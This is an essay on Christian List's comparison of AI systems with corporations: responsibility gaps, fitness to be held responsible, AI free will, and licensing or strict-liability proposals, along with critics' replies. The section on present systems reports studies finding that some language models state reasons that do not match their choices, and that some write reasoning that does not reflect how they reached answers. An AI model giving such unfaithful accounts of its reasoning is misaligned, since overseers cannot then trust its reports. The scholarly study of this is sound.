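# Christian List on responsibility gaps, legal personhood and regulating AI like corporations

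## What is a responsibility gap, and why does List compare AI systems with corporations?

A responsibility gap arises when nobody is fully responsible for a harm because a company or machine did it, though a human who did the same would have been responsible. Philosophers discuss such gaps both for organisations, such as companies and states, and for machines that learn or act without close supervision. Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, thinks the two cases have a good deal in common. With the philosopher Philip Pettit, he wrote *Group Agency* (2011), which treats companies, courts and states as agents in their own right. List (2021) applied that theory to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. People have long argued about who is accountable when a company does harm, and List proposes using their answers as a template for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions on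 their own. He calls the paper exploratory and credits the philosopher Migle Laukyte and the legal scholar Lawrence Solum with noticing the parallel earlier.

### What makes a company an agent

The comparison needs a definition of agency that can cover people, companies and machines alike. For List, an intentional agent is an entity that meets three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are (its beliefs).
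- It has states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals).
- It can act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. An earlier chapter, List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, allows that even a thermostat can meet them, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating to close the difference. Knowing that something is an intentional agent therefore gives us very little basis for deciding whether to blame it. The 2021 paper deals with systems that make consequential decisions in surroundings nobody fully controls, and leaves aside devices such as robot floor cleaners.

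A group agent is an organised collective, such as a company or state, that is an intentional agent distinct from its members. One objection is that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is just shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend. List replies that economists explain what a firm does by treating it as a single rational player, and that scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War in the same way. He argues that if we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property, just as physicists' need for gravity gives us a reason to believe in gravity.

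The argument covers only collectives whose behaviour calls for this kind of explanation. That excludes pedestrians on a street, and also workers on strike, who act together but remain individual agents. The argument also depends on a disputable claim about social science. A critic who regards the economist's profit-maximising firm as a useful fiction will not accept that firms have goals. List replies only that we should take our best theories literally unless we have some special reason to doubt them.

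AI researchers already describe their systems as agents that take in information and act on it, so the definition extends fairly easily to machines. List goes further and suggests that a group agent is itself a kind of AI system, with people and procedures as its hardware instead of a robot's electronics. In *Q&A*, an interview from October 2026 (Franklin and Rachman 2026), List calls group agents "arguably the first instances of artificial agents that humankind has had." The Roman Catholic Church is his example of a very old one.

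### The ferry case and a definition

List takes from Pettit the example of the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover. Nearly two hundred people died. An official inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, was extremely sloppy and had poor routines of checking and management. But the survey article *Responsibility Gaps* quotes Pettit's account that the courts penalised nobody "in what might seem to be an appropriate measure." They could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault, and they did not treat the company as capable of being at fault itself.

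One could accept that outcome. Someone who thinks that only human beings can be responsible would add up the failings of crew, managers and directors, and put the rest down to bad luck. List concedes that a shortfall can be regrettable without there being a further culprit. If an unforeseeable crush of pedestrians injures people in a town centre and nobody did anything wrong, nobody is responsible. The ferry case differs because the harm came from the conduct of an agent, a company that ran ships in pursuit of its own aims. Whether the company could bear responsibility still depends on whether it had the moral agency, knowledge and control that List requires.

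For a definition, List adapts one by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A responsibility gap occurs when

1. a "merely minimal agent", meaning an entity that can act but that we do not treat as a bearer of responsibility, does something;
2. no one else is fully responsible for it; and
3. a normal human person who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it.

List added the word "fully". In Himmelreich's version, the second condition is that no one is responsible at all. List's looser wording fits the ferry case better. The survey similarly describes the standard cases as ones in which some individuals are responsible for part of the harm, but their shares of responsibility don't match what the harm seems to call for.

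To see how the conditions work, suppose an investment fund runs an AI trading system that keeps learning as it trades. The developer tested it for two years, the fund's risk staff set limits on its holdings, and a regulator reviewed both the tests and the limits. One afternoon the system sells a bond in rapid bursts and continues as the price collapses. It stays within every limit, but its selling destroys a large part of several pension funds' savings.

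The system easily meets the first condition because it tracks prices, pursues profit and acts, and nobody regards it as answerable. The second condition holds only if everyone really was careful. If the developer had skipped a standard test, much of the responsibility would fall on the developer, and the gap would shrink or close. The third condition requires more than large losses, since a human trader who loses money through bad luck is not to blame. This case meets it because a human trader would have had to answer for continuing to sell into a collapse that the selling was causing, when the prices were visible on the screen.

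### Learning machines and killer robots

Matthias argued that machines open such gaps in *The responsibility gap* (2004), before List's paper. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual specifies what it will do in normal use. An operator who follows the manual can predict the results, and so has control and is responsible for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house by using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

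Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how hard each crossing was, and uses these records to steer. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on experience gathered on Mars, which was never part of the program. Matthias makes the same argument about a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. More testing would not remove these errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors in order to learn. As programming techniques advance, the programmer changes from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms", and control passes to the machine and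 its surroundings. Society can either stop using such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

List quotes this argument but disagrees in a parenthesis, saying that unpredictability alone is not enough to excuse manufacturers and operators. List does not argue for this there, but it is reasonable. A firm that sells a product knowing it will sometimes do things nobody foresaw has chosen to take that risk, and is responsible for that choice even if it could not predict the particular act. Matthias nearly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the maker of the lift might still be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. List's gap is therefore narrower than Matthias's. It arises when the people involved took the risk with due care and the system still did harm.

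Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gets to the gap by elimination. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. There is no malfunction and no confusion in the orders. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, and a human pilot who acted on them would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

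- **The programmer.** If the designers warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong target, the buyers took on that risk. And a system that learns from experience can make choices that its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commanding officer.** If the weapon were merely unpredictable, Sparrow would hold the officer responsible, as we do when artillery shells land off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some degree of autonomy it becomes unfair to blame the officer.
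- **The machine.** Sparrow rules this out because we could not punish it in any sense that matters.

Sparrow compares such weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to answer for what they do. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. This conclusion is about future weapons, as Sparrow considered those in service in 2007 still comparable to other long-range arms.

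Sparrow's treatment of artillery supports List against Matthias, because Sparrow firmly believes in the gap but does not think unpredictability produces it. Sparrow relies on a stronger premise, that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This seems too strong, since someone who hires a killer is responsible for the killing even though the killer is a fully autonomous adult. List does not need the premise. On List's account, the people around a new agent can still bear some responsibility, and the remaining question is how much.

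### Why the human shares may not add up

According to List, a person can be responsible for a company's act through one of three roles. A manager or official who knowingly and willingly carries out the act has an enacting role. Directors, owners, shareholders and regulators have an authorising role, and founders and others who set up the organisation have a design role. Merely belonging to the company or contributing to what it does is not enough, since a member may contribute unwittingly or under duress. The same roles exist around an AI system. Its operator has the enacting role, its owner, provider or regulator has the authorising role, and its manufacturer or software designer has the design role.

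Each role brings duties, above all a duty of care before the system goes into use. But people's responsibility in these roles depends on what they did and knew, and their shares need not add up to the responsibility that one person would have borne for doing the same thing. In the trading case, the developer can point to two years of tests, the risk staff to their trading limits and the regulator to its review. Each may deserve some blame, but it would be a coincidence if the total came to as much as a trader would deserve for knowingly selling into the crash.

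List argues that a company's responsibility need not come down to that of its members, even though everything a company does depends on what they do. His formal argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors of a ferry company will open a new route only if the route will pay (p) and the fleet can sail it safely (q).

| | p: it will pay | q: it is safe | p and q: open it |
|---|---|---|---|
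| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two of the three directors accept p, two accept q, and two reject "p and q". If the board follows the majority on every line, it contradicts itself, holding that the route will be profitable, that it is safe, and that it is not both. To act coherently, the board has to overrule a majority somewhere. It could vote on p and q separately and let the decision follow, but it would then open a route that two of its three directors oppose.

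List gives a more extreme version in which three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract, which requires that the defendant did the act, that the contract prohibited it and that the contract was valid. Each judge answers no to just one of these questions, a different one in each case, so all three think the defendant is not liable. But two of the three judges answer yes to each question, so a court that reasons from its majority answers finds the defendant liable. If people are responsible only for outcomes they supported, no judge is responsible for this verdict. More generally, a group that decides democratically and wants consistent views on logically connected issues cannot always follow the majority on every issue.

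The theorems show that we cannot work out a group's view on an issue just from its members' views on that issue. They do not by themselves show that the members bear no responsibility. Director B knew how the board reached its decisions and took part anyway, and one could reasonably hold B responsible for that. List recognizes this difficulty and suggests a subtler test for a different case, in which a vote is won by so wide a margin that no single vote made a difference. Under this test, a voter bears some responsibility if their vote was a necessary part of some set of votes sufficient for the result. The theorems therefore rule out the simplest ways of dividing a group's responsibility among its members, but List's conclusion that no general scheme can always do so goes somewhat further than what they prove.

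There is no such theorem for AI systems. List admits this in a footnote, after a referee pointed it out, but denies that it weakens the case. The theorems were needed for companies because a company's attitudes consist in its members' attitudes, combined by the company's procedures, which can suggest that the company is nothing over and above its members. An AI system's designers and operators cause its attitudes, much as parents help to cause the character of their grown-up children, but its attitudes do not consist in theirs or anyone else's, so the same suspicion does not arise. List adds that a company cannot act unless some of its members do, while an AI system can run with little or no human input, and that a system which evolved in an artificial environment might have no human designer at all.

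This argument does show whose act it was, since if the trading system is an agent, the selling was its act and not the developer's. It gives much weaker support to the claim that human responsibility falls short, because someone who only causes a harm can still be fully responsible for it. A person who poisons a well only causes the deaths that follow, but is fully to blame for them. In the trading case, the developer's share of responsibility is limited by the care the developer took, not by the difference between causing and constituting. List writes cautiously that how much others answer for what an AI system does will vary from case to case, and that there is "no guarantee" that their shares will add up to full responsibility.

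### Is the AI gap a new problem?

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, denies that AI has produced a new kind of gap and reduces the supposed gap to one of two older problems. One is collective agency, the question of whether an organised group can be responsible. The other is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Which problem we face depends on what sort of agent we take an AI system to be. Llorca Albareda (2024), a conference abstract also titled *Uncovering the Gap*, lists the options. If AI systems are moral agents that can bear responsibility, we should understand them on the model of responsible groups. If they are moral agents that cannot bear responsibility, or are not moral agents at all, only the humans involved can be responsible, and the problem is one of many hands.

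The first of these results should not trouble List much, because he more or less proposes that we think about responsible AI systems as we think about responsible companies. The second is a real challenge, because most people would say that today's trading systems cannot bear responsibility. If they are right, the gap in our example is just the familiar difficulty of dividing blame among a developer, a fund and a regulator.

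But responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands are not quite the same. The survey *Responsibility Gaps* observes that not every gap involves many people, since the standard voting cases need only three. With machines, one person can be enough. Suppose that one person designs, tests, owns and runs the trading system, and does all of it carefully. The definition can still apply, because a human trader who did what the system did would have had more to answer for than this person does. Having many people involved can still widen a gap or make it harder to see. Llorca Albareda is more convincing about how much is new. The 2024 abstract grants that AI brings new things to be responsible for (the large databases and the criteria used in training), and that the number and spread of these systems give the problem a greater impact than it had with earlier technologies.

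In the interview with Franklin and Rachman, List says the existing debate about group agents at least supplies a template for thinking about AI, but "I'm not suggesting that all of this carries over directly to the AI case." The voting theorems do not carry over, and neither does the usual remedy. When no employee, manager or board member is liable for what a company did, the law in many places can hold the company itself liable and make it pay compensation. That works because a company has assets for a court to take, and List asks in the interview what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

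## Could an AI system itself be fit to be held responsible?

The gap would close if the trading system were responsible for the losses, but List warns that this is no reason to believe that it is. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, and we do not conclude that the hurricane is to blame. List had made the same point about companies in the 2019 chapter, with a qualification he credits to the philosopher Hein Duijf: anyone who finds such gaps undesirable has reason to revise their theory of responsibility, but could do so by changing the standards for individuals.

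### Three conditions

Before we can hold something responsible, then, we have to show that it has the right capacities. List gives three conditions for what he, following Pettit, calls fitness to be held responsible:

- **Moral agency.** The entity can judge its choices right or wrong, and can respond appropriately to those judgements. This excludes animals, which pursue goals but, List thinks, cannot make such judgements.
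- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to assess its choices morally, or reasonable access to it. This excludes victims of brainwashing, and people whose surroundings keep the relevant facts from them.
- **Control.** It has the control it needs to choose between its options. This excludes people who act under a compulsion.

List assumes that these conditions, perhaps with some fine-tuning, are necessary and jointly sufficient. He does not argue that they are sufficient, though this assumption is important because the conditions include neither consciousness nor the ability to suffer.

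The trading system meets the conditions for responsibility unevenly. It has price data but may have no information about the pensioners whose savings it is destroying. It has some control over its orders. It clearly lacks moral agency, because it can detect that a sale would lose money or break a limit but not that the sale would be wrong.

Well-organised companies have procedures for deciding what the company may and may not do, and for acting on the decision. List gives compliance departments and ethics committees as examples. Pettit calls such an entity conversable, meaning that we can challenge it with reasons and it can give reasons in reply. If a passenger complains that a ferry company's crews skip their safety checks, the company can pass the complaint to a safety committee, which can accept it and change the rules, or reject it and explain why. By contrast, we can reward or frighten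 a dog, but a moral argument will have no effect on it.

Under List's condition, a company with poor procedures can still be fit to be held responsible, because the condition requires only a capacity. Townsend Thoresen arguably had that capacity and neglected to use it, if its board could have set up proper checks. If the condition required good procedures, the sloppiest companies might be the least fit to be held responsible.

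List argues that agency can exist in brains, organisations and computers. If moral judgement can also be realised in different materials, then being electronic does not in itself prevent a system from being capable of it. List claims only that responsible AI systems are possible in principle. He says that first-generation systems "do not come close", and that whether a particular system qualifies is an empirical question, just as it is for a particular company. The argument assumes that moral judgement depends on what a system can do, and someone who thinks it requires feelings will reject that assumption.

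### Control and free will

The control condition may look hopeless for a machine that simply runs its program. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, a paper he finished revising in August 2025, argues that it is not. An entity has free will, in List's sense, if it

1. is an intentional agent;
2. sometimes has more than one course of action open to it; and
3. has causal control, meaning that its own beliefs, goals and intentions make the difference to what it does.

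List tests whether a system meets these conditions in the same way he tests whether companies are agents, by asking whether we need to ascribe the conditions to the system to explain its behaviour. As before, such a need is evidence that the system meets them, but not proof.

Some critics deny that language models are intentional agents, because they give different answers to different users and may only be producing statistically likely words. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode positions in space and time. He agrees with the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann that whether such models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

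Determinism poses a problem for the second condition. When we ask why the trading system sold instead of waiting, we assume it could have waited. But if its program is deterministic, the exact state of the computer allowed only one outcome. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Many states of the computer's memory can realise the same beliefs and goals. If we hold only the beliefs and goals fixed, more than one action may be possible, even though each exact memory state leads to just one. He says the same about humans, whose brains may also be deterministic.

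List uses two tests for causal control. His intention to vote "yes" in a committee causes him to raise his arm if he would not have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it with the intention in other similar circumstances. In the trading case, we would ask whether the sales depend in this way on the system's goal of reducing its holdings. If we can explain the sales only in terms of the low-level computation, the system lacks causal control.

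A program does not pass these tests just by picking the best option. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the move it rates highest, but we can equally well describe it as following a fixed rule that takes each position to the next, so List sees no need to call it a choosing agent. For a very complex system, a description in terms of fixed rules may be infeasible in practice. This criterion is slightly awkward, because a better theory of neural networks could remove our grounds for ascribing free will to a system that had not changed. List can reply that we would have discovered a mistake, since explaining the system as a choosing agent was only evidence that it had free will.

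List says that free will of this kind is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. He says that animals may have it, and that responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought. Reports of later work have blurred the distinction between free will and responsibility. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* (2025) describes a study in which the psychology researcher Frank Martela applied the ideas of List and the philosopher Daniel Dennett to two agents built on language models, and found that they met all three conditions for free will. Neuroscience News added that autonomy may shift moral accountability from developers to AI agents, but on List's view meeting those conditions is not enough to cause that shift.

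*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues, on related grounds, that List's conditions are necessary but insufficient, because they describe only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without constant supervision. Free will strong enough for responsibility would also require being able to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which would in turn require consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. The paper warns that developers will otherwise excuse themselves by saying the system decided.

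This is partly a dispute about the word "free", since List agrees that his three conditions for free will are not enough for responsibility. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* also says he treats beliefs and goals as convenient summaries that cause nothing, which is hard to reconcile with his condition of causal control. It cites experiments in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they thought the robots were conscious. These experiments show how people ordinarily apply the concept, and people could be wrong. But the demand that an agent be able to revise its ultimate goals is substantive, and List's three conditions don't guarantee that ability.

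### Are a company's reasons borrowed?

A referee objected to List's comparison between companies and AI systems on the grounds that a company may respond to moral reasons only because the people in it do. The ethics committee understands the passenger's complaint because its members understand it. An AI system has no human members who could give it this understanding.

List replies that a company need only be conversable as a whole, by whatever means. An AI system would need some other mechanism, and he sees no reason why there could not be one. This seems right, but companies show only that we can build a conversable whole out of conversable parts, which an AI system would not have.

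A human being is a better example than a company. List's paper on free will quotes Dennett's remark that we are each "made of mindless robots and nothing else", meaning our cells. People can understand a complaint about ferry safety even though no single neuron does. This makes it hard to insist that moral understanding can come only from parts that already have it, so the case for responsible machines depends less on companies on this point than List's comparison suggests.

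The objection is harder to answer if responsibility requires consciousness somewhere. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, discusses the philosopher Stephanie Collins's view that a responsible agent must be capable of felt awareness that it will do wrong. On her view, a company can meet this condition through its members, but a machine cannot. Courtenage answers that small children are conscious without being responsible, and that we boycott and blame companies although we know they are not conscious. The point about children shows only that consciousness is not enough for responsibility, which Collins can accept. The point about companies does not refute her either, because the companies we blame have conscious members.

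### Values that somebody else put there

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that even if engineers built a machine with all the capacities that responsibility seems to require, it would still matter how the machine acquired them. They borrow Alfred Mele's examples of psychological twins. Ann spends twelve hours a day on philosophy because of values she developed herself. Her twin has the same values and habits, but someone else implanted them. Only Ann is autonomous, even though the two are alike in every relevant mental capacity. An engineered robot resembles the twin. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that robots cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires, because they are engineered.

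Hakli and Mäkelä do not think companies can be responsible either. They argue that the members give a company its purpose and its way of making decisions. Its views sometimes differ from theirs, as in the voting puzzle, because they set it up to work that way. A company also acts only through its members, who keep control over their own parts in what it does, so ultimate responsibility stays with them. If this is right, List's template already fails for companies, before he applies it to AI. But the argument fits a small partnership better than a large company, where most people join long after others have fixed the purpose and the procedures.

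Courtenage agrees about machines but not about companies. He distinguishes between limiting what someone can do and controlling what they want. If X secretly arranges things so that Y can only do things that hurt Z, Y may still be responsible, because hurting Z may be what Y wants. But if X plants the desire to hurt Z in Y's mind, Y is not responsible. Courtenage argues that a machine's design controls it in this second way, by giving it the beliefs and desires from which it chooses. A company has a design too, but its board members bring their own convictions and can rewrite its policies because of them, so the manipulation is only partial and does not excuse the company.

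Courtenage says that letting the machine make random choices would not help, since the randomness would be part of the design. Letting it rewrite its own code would not help either, since it would decide what to rewrite based on the original design.

This last argument may rule out human responsibility too. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, and after some years of killing rejects those values and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine this story about a robot. But the son must also have used capacities that his genes and upbringing gave him, so if starting from something one didn't choose rules out responsibility, nobody is responsible for anything.

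Courtenage concedes that a design might be weak enough to leave a machine responsible. His example is a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn from people how to do it. He does not say how weak the design would have to be.

The manipulation objection also works best in the cases where we have least need to hold the machine responsible. Someone who plants a murderous desire in another person's mind is responsible for the murder. If designers were like this, they would be responsible for what their machines did, and there would be no responsibility gap to fill. (Courtenage leaves it to others to say who is responsible.) The gap arises in cases like our trading system. Its developer neither wanted nor foresaw the selling, and the system's habits came partly from its own experience of trading, so it is a stretch to call this manipulation.

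It does expose an omission in List's account, however, because none of his three conditions concerns how an agent acquired its values. He brings up brainwashing only as something that deprives people of information. If Ann's twin is not responsible, List will have to add something to the condition of control. But List treats behaviour only as evidence of what is going on inside, so Courtenage is not quite fair to complain that he judges machines purely by what we can observe and so could not detect hidden manipulation.

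### Can we punish a machine?

Sparrow ruled out blaming the machine. As Hakli and Mäkelä summarise his argument, we can hold someone responsible only if it is at least conceptually possible to reward or punish them, and a robot cannot suffer. Courtenage replies that companies cannot suffer either, yet we punish them.

The reply refutes the claim that punishment always requires suffering, but it leaves open how to punish a machine. A court can fine a company or withdraw its licence, and List points out in the interview with Franklin and Rachman that some jurisdictions have extended corporate liability from civil to criminal law. A fine matters to a company because it needs money to pursue its goals and the people who run it would rather not lose money. List asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system, which is harder to answer.

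Switching off or retraining the trading system would protect the pension funds in future, but we also switch off or repair a faulty lift, and nobody thinks of that as punishing it. A penalty would deter the system only if the system could foresee it and take it into account when deciding what to do. An AI system with goals might do this, whether or not it felt anything. The system also could not pay compensation if it owned nothing.

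List's three conditions do not mention punishment, and he could reasonably say that they don't need to. A murderer who dies before the trial can't be punished but is still responsible for the murder. By the same reasoning, a machine could be responsible even if it couldn't be punished. That would be less help to the pensioners, who could blame the machine but would still be without their savings.

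### How do present systems fare?

In a footnote to the 2021 paper, List says he is not claiming that truly conversable AI systems already exist. Language models have since become fluent in moral argument. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Dillion and colleagues (2025) suggesting that people can find models' moral advice at least as good as that of professional ethicists. But a conversable agent must also act on the reasons it gives, or there would be little point in challenging them.

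Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, compared the reasons models give with the choices they make. They gave 13 language models six moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of a man deciding whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. They presented each one in three ways and collected more than 600 answers. Another language model sorted the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with roughly 20% for human adults.

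For most models, the stated reasons broadly matched the choices. The association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models regularly argued from high principle while choosing as someone at a lower stage would, which Kasat and colleagues call "moral decoupling". The gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest in two large models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

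Kasat and colleagues also found that each model argued at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma, and they take this as a sign that the models were not really reasoning about the problems. That inference seems too quick, because a person who consistently argued from universal principles would also stay at one stage, while still reaching different verdicts in different cases.

The match between a model's reasons and its choices is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could choose an answer first and then produce reasons to fit it. Kasat and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote out reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers.

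Neither study was designed to test conversability, so applying their results to it is an inference. A model whose stated reasons do not produce its choices is like a shipping company with an ethics committee that answers every complaint well but whose decisions never reach the people who run the ships. We might win an argument with the model without affecting what it does next. People also invent reasons after the fact, though, and an occasional mismatch does not stop us from treating them as responsible. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse.

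To settle the matter, researchers would have to give a model good and bad objections to something it is doing and see whether only the good ones change its behavior. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call for similar tests in *Nature*. They describe a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it, and propose evaluations to distinguish imitation from understanding. According to UAB, one author's university, the paper explains why current tests cannot establish that a model is morally competent.

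## What should regulators require before AI systems make high-stakes decisions?

Since nobody can yet show that an AI system is morally competent, regulators have to decide what to allow in the meantime. List answers with two parallel proposals:

- Regulators should let people create and run powerful group agents, such as companies in high-stakes settings, only if structures are in place to ensure that these group agents are fit to be held responsible for what they do.
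- Regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if structures are in place to ensure that the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible for what the systems do.

Both would work as conditions on a licence. Before operating, a ferry company would have to show that it had procedures for judging its own conduct and acting on those judgements. The regulator could also restrict what the company did and require it to have enough money or insurance to pay fines and compensation. For an AI system, the applicant would have to show that the system met the three conditions of fitness, or that legal representatives had taken on full responsibility for it. There would also have to be assets, financial guarantees or insurance to cover fines and compensation. List leaves it to society to decide which settings count as high-stakes.

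Only AI systems can qualify by having another party take on their liability. List calls this transfer a backup, but he thought the AI systems of 2021 fell well short of moral agency, so nearly all of them would have had to rely on it.

The second proposal's wording is a little puzzling. Suppose the investment fund names its head of risk as the trading system's legal representative. She is a moral agent, but she didn't know that the system was about to sell into a collapsing market and had no control over the individual bursts of sales. If she had met all three conditions for those sales, there would probably have been no responsibility gap. So a legal representative must be someone who agrees beforehand to answer for the system and can afford to, which makes this a rule about liability more than about moral responsibility.

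We could try to give the representative real control by having a person approve every decision. Buddeberg (2026) writes in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that this person would have to understand how the system works and what it proposes, weigh the moral and legal considerations, and have enough time to do so. Buddeberg doubts that this is achievable in many cases. Requiring approval for every decision would also defeat the purpose of a system that trades in rapid bursts.

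The licence is meant to stop firms from avoiding liability by handing decisions to AI. A fund whose traders could be sued for reckless selling might give the same trades to a machine, then say that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. List says nobody should escape the consequences of harmful actions because "the algorithm did it". His proposal would require someone to accept liability before the trading began. Preventing this abuse is a good reason for the rule even if true responsibility gaps are rare, because a firm can also exploit uncertainty about who is to blame.

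### Programmed rules and learned judgement

List illustrates why a machine might need moral judgement with a self-driving car that has a child on the road ahead. The car can hit the child, or swerve and either break a parked car's mirror or slightly injure its passengers. The right choice is easy here, but nobody could write it down for every situation a car might meet. List concludes that the car has to assess situations for itself, and describes two ways of building such a system.

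Engineers could program moral constraints into a self-driving car, which would require them to state the norms precisely enough for a machine to follow. Or they could train it on thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the morally desirable response, and let it extend the pattern to new situations. Systems learn to read chest X-rays similarly, from images paired with diagnoses.

Programmed constraints are easier to check in advance, but moral norms are extremely hard to codify. A system trained on enough examples may come closer to human judgement, but its reliability is harder to verify. This makes licensing difficult, because the authority has to decide before a self-driving car is on the road. An inspector could easily confirm that a car obeyed the rule "never swerve if a passenger might be hurt", but that car would hit a child in its path rather than put a passenger at risk.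 A trained car would probably swerve, but the inspector couldn't be sure what it would do if there were also a cyclist in the next lane.

It isn't clear that either of the methods List presents for implementing moral agency would produce a moral agent in his sense. A car that has learned to swerve does what a good driver would do, but if it chose wrongly, we couldn't get it to see that by reasoning with it. The methods most obviously offer good behaviour, which may be all a regulator needs from a car.

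List also supports the "ethical black box" proposed by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously record a system's sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions after an accident. The record could reveal that a person was at fault, though it wouldn't make the system itself any more responsible. If the trading system's record showed that its own sales were driving down the price, and that the developer had never tested for this, the developer would bear more responsibility and the responsibility gap would shrink.

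A record is of little use if nobody can interpret it, and the internal workings of neural networks are notoriously hard to interpret. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest that regulators require logs, version control and reviews after incidents. Courts could then draw adverse inferences against a defendant who controlled a system but cannot reconstruct what it did. That would give firms a reason to keep usable records.

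List suggests strict liability, as in the food industry, for systems that we still want to use but can't realistically make responsible. The system's owners or operators would be liable for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove fault, negligence or intention. He expects this to encourage safer systems and to make owners buy insurance. He adds that society must still decide whether to let systems without "at least a modicum of moral agency" make high-stakes decisions at all.

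### The medical case against List

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, Da Silva (2022) rejects both the demand for moral AI and the backup. Even the best healthcare systems injure and misdiagnose many patients. If medical AI keeps improving, it may become very good at diagnosis without ever becoming a moral agent. Building moral agents may not be feasible, and even with the narrower fix of correcting training data for bias, medical systems have still given biased results. Requiring moral agency could therefore keep a life-saving tool from patients, when regulators could simply monitor its performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

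List can answer this part of the objection because he asks for moral agency "and/or" a liability transfer, so a hospital could use the tool as long as someone accepted liability for it. Da Silva recognizes this, so the objection depends on what is wrong with the transfer.

Da Silva objects mainly that strict liability is unfair, because it would make people fully liable in exactly the cases where they are not fully responsible, "just so society can deem someone responsible." List himself used the example of a hurricane to argue that we should not call something responsible merely to fill a gap.

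But the hurricane argument was about blame, which strict liability does not require. A court can make a food company pay for an illness it could not have prevented, on the grounds that the company chose to sell the food and profits from it. If neither the developer nor the hospital pays for a wrong diagnosis, the patient bears the cost, despite being even less responsible than they are. Da Silva agrees that victims should receive compensation, so the disagreement is about where the money should come from.

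The medical case creates a harder problem for List if we look at incentives instead of fairness. Suppose that doctors misdiagnose 50 patients in every thousand, ten of them through negligence, and that an AI tool misdiagnoses only 30. A hospital that is liable only for negligent errors by its doctors, but for all errors by the tool, will compensate ten patients if it uses doctors and 30 if it uses the tool. It then has a financial reason to use doctors, even though they misdiagnose more patients. The figures are invented, but the same incentive could arise wherever the law is stricter with a machine than with the person it replaces. List may be right that strict liability encourages developers to make AI systems safer, but it could also discourage hospitals from using systems that are already safer than people.

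Da Silva adds that existing strict liability, such as liability for bad food, deals with much smaller harms than a mistaken military strike by an AI system. This argument is less persuasive, since many countries hold nuclear power station operators strictly liable for accidents, usually with compulsory insurance.

Da Silva also objects to the comparison with companies. A company consists of its members, its board controls it, and some people have agreed to take legal responsibility for it. Nobody has that relationship to a diagnostic tool that keeps learning after it is sold. The programmers lose contact with it and the hospital cannot follow every change, so no one is an obvious choice to be liable. If the developer's company accepts liability, that is ordinary corporate liability, and comparing AI systems to companies has added nothing.

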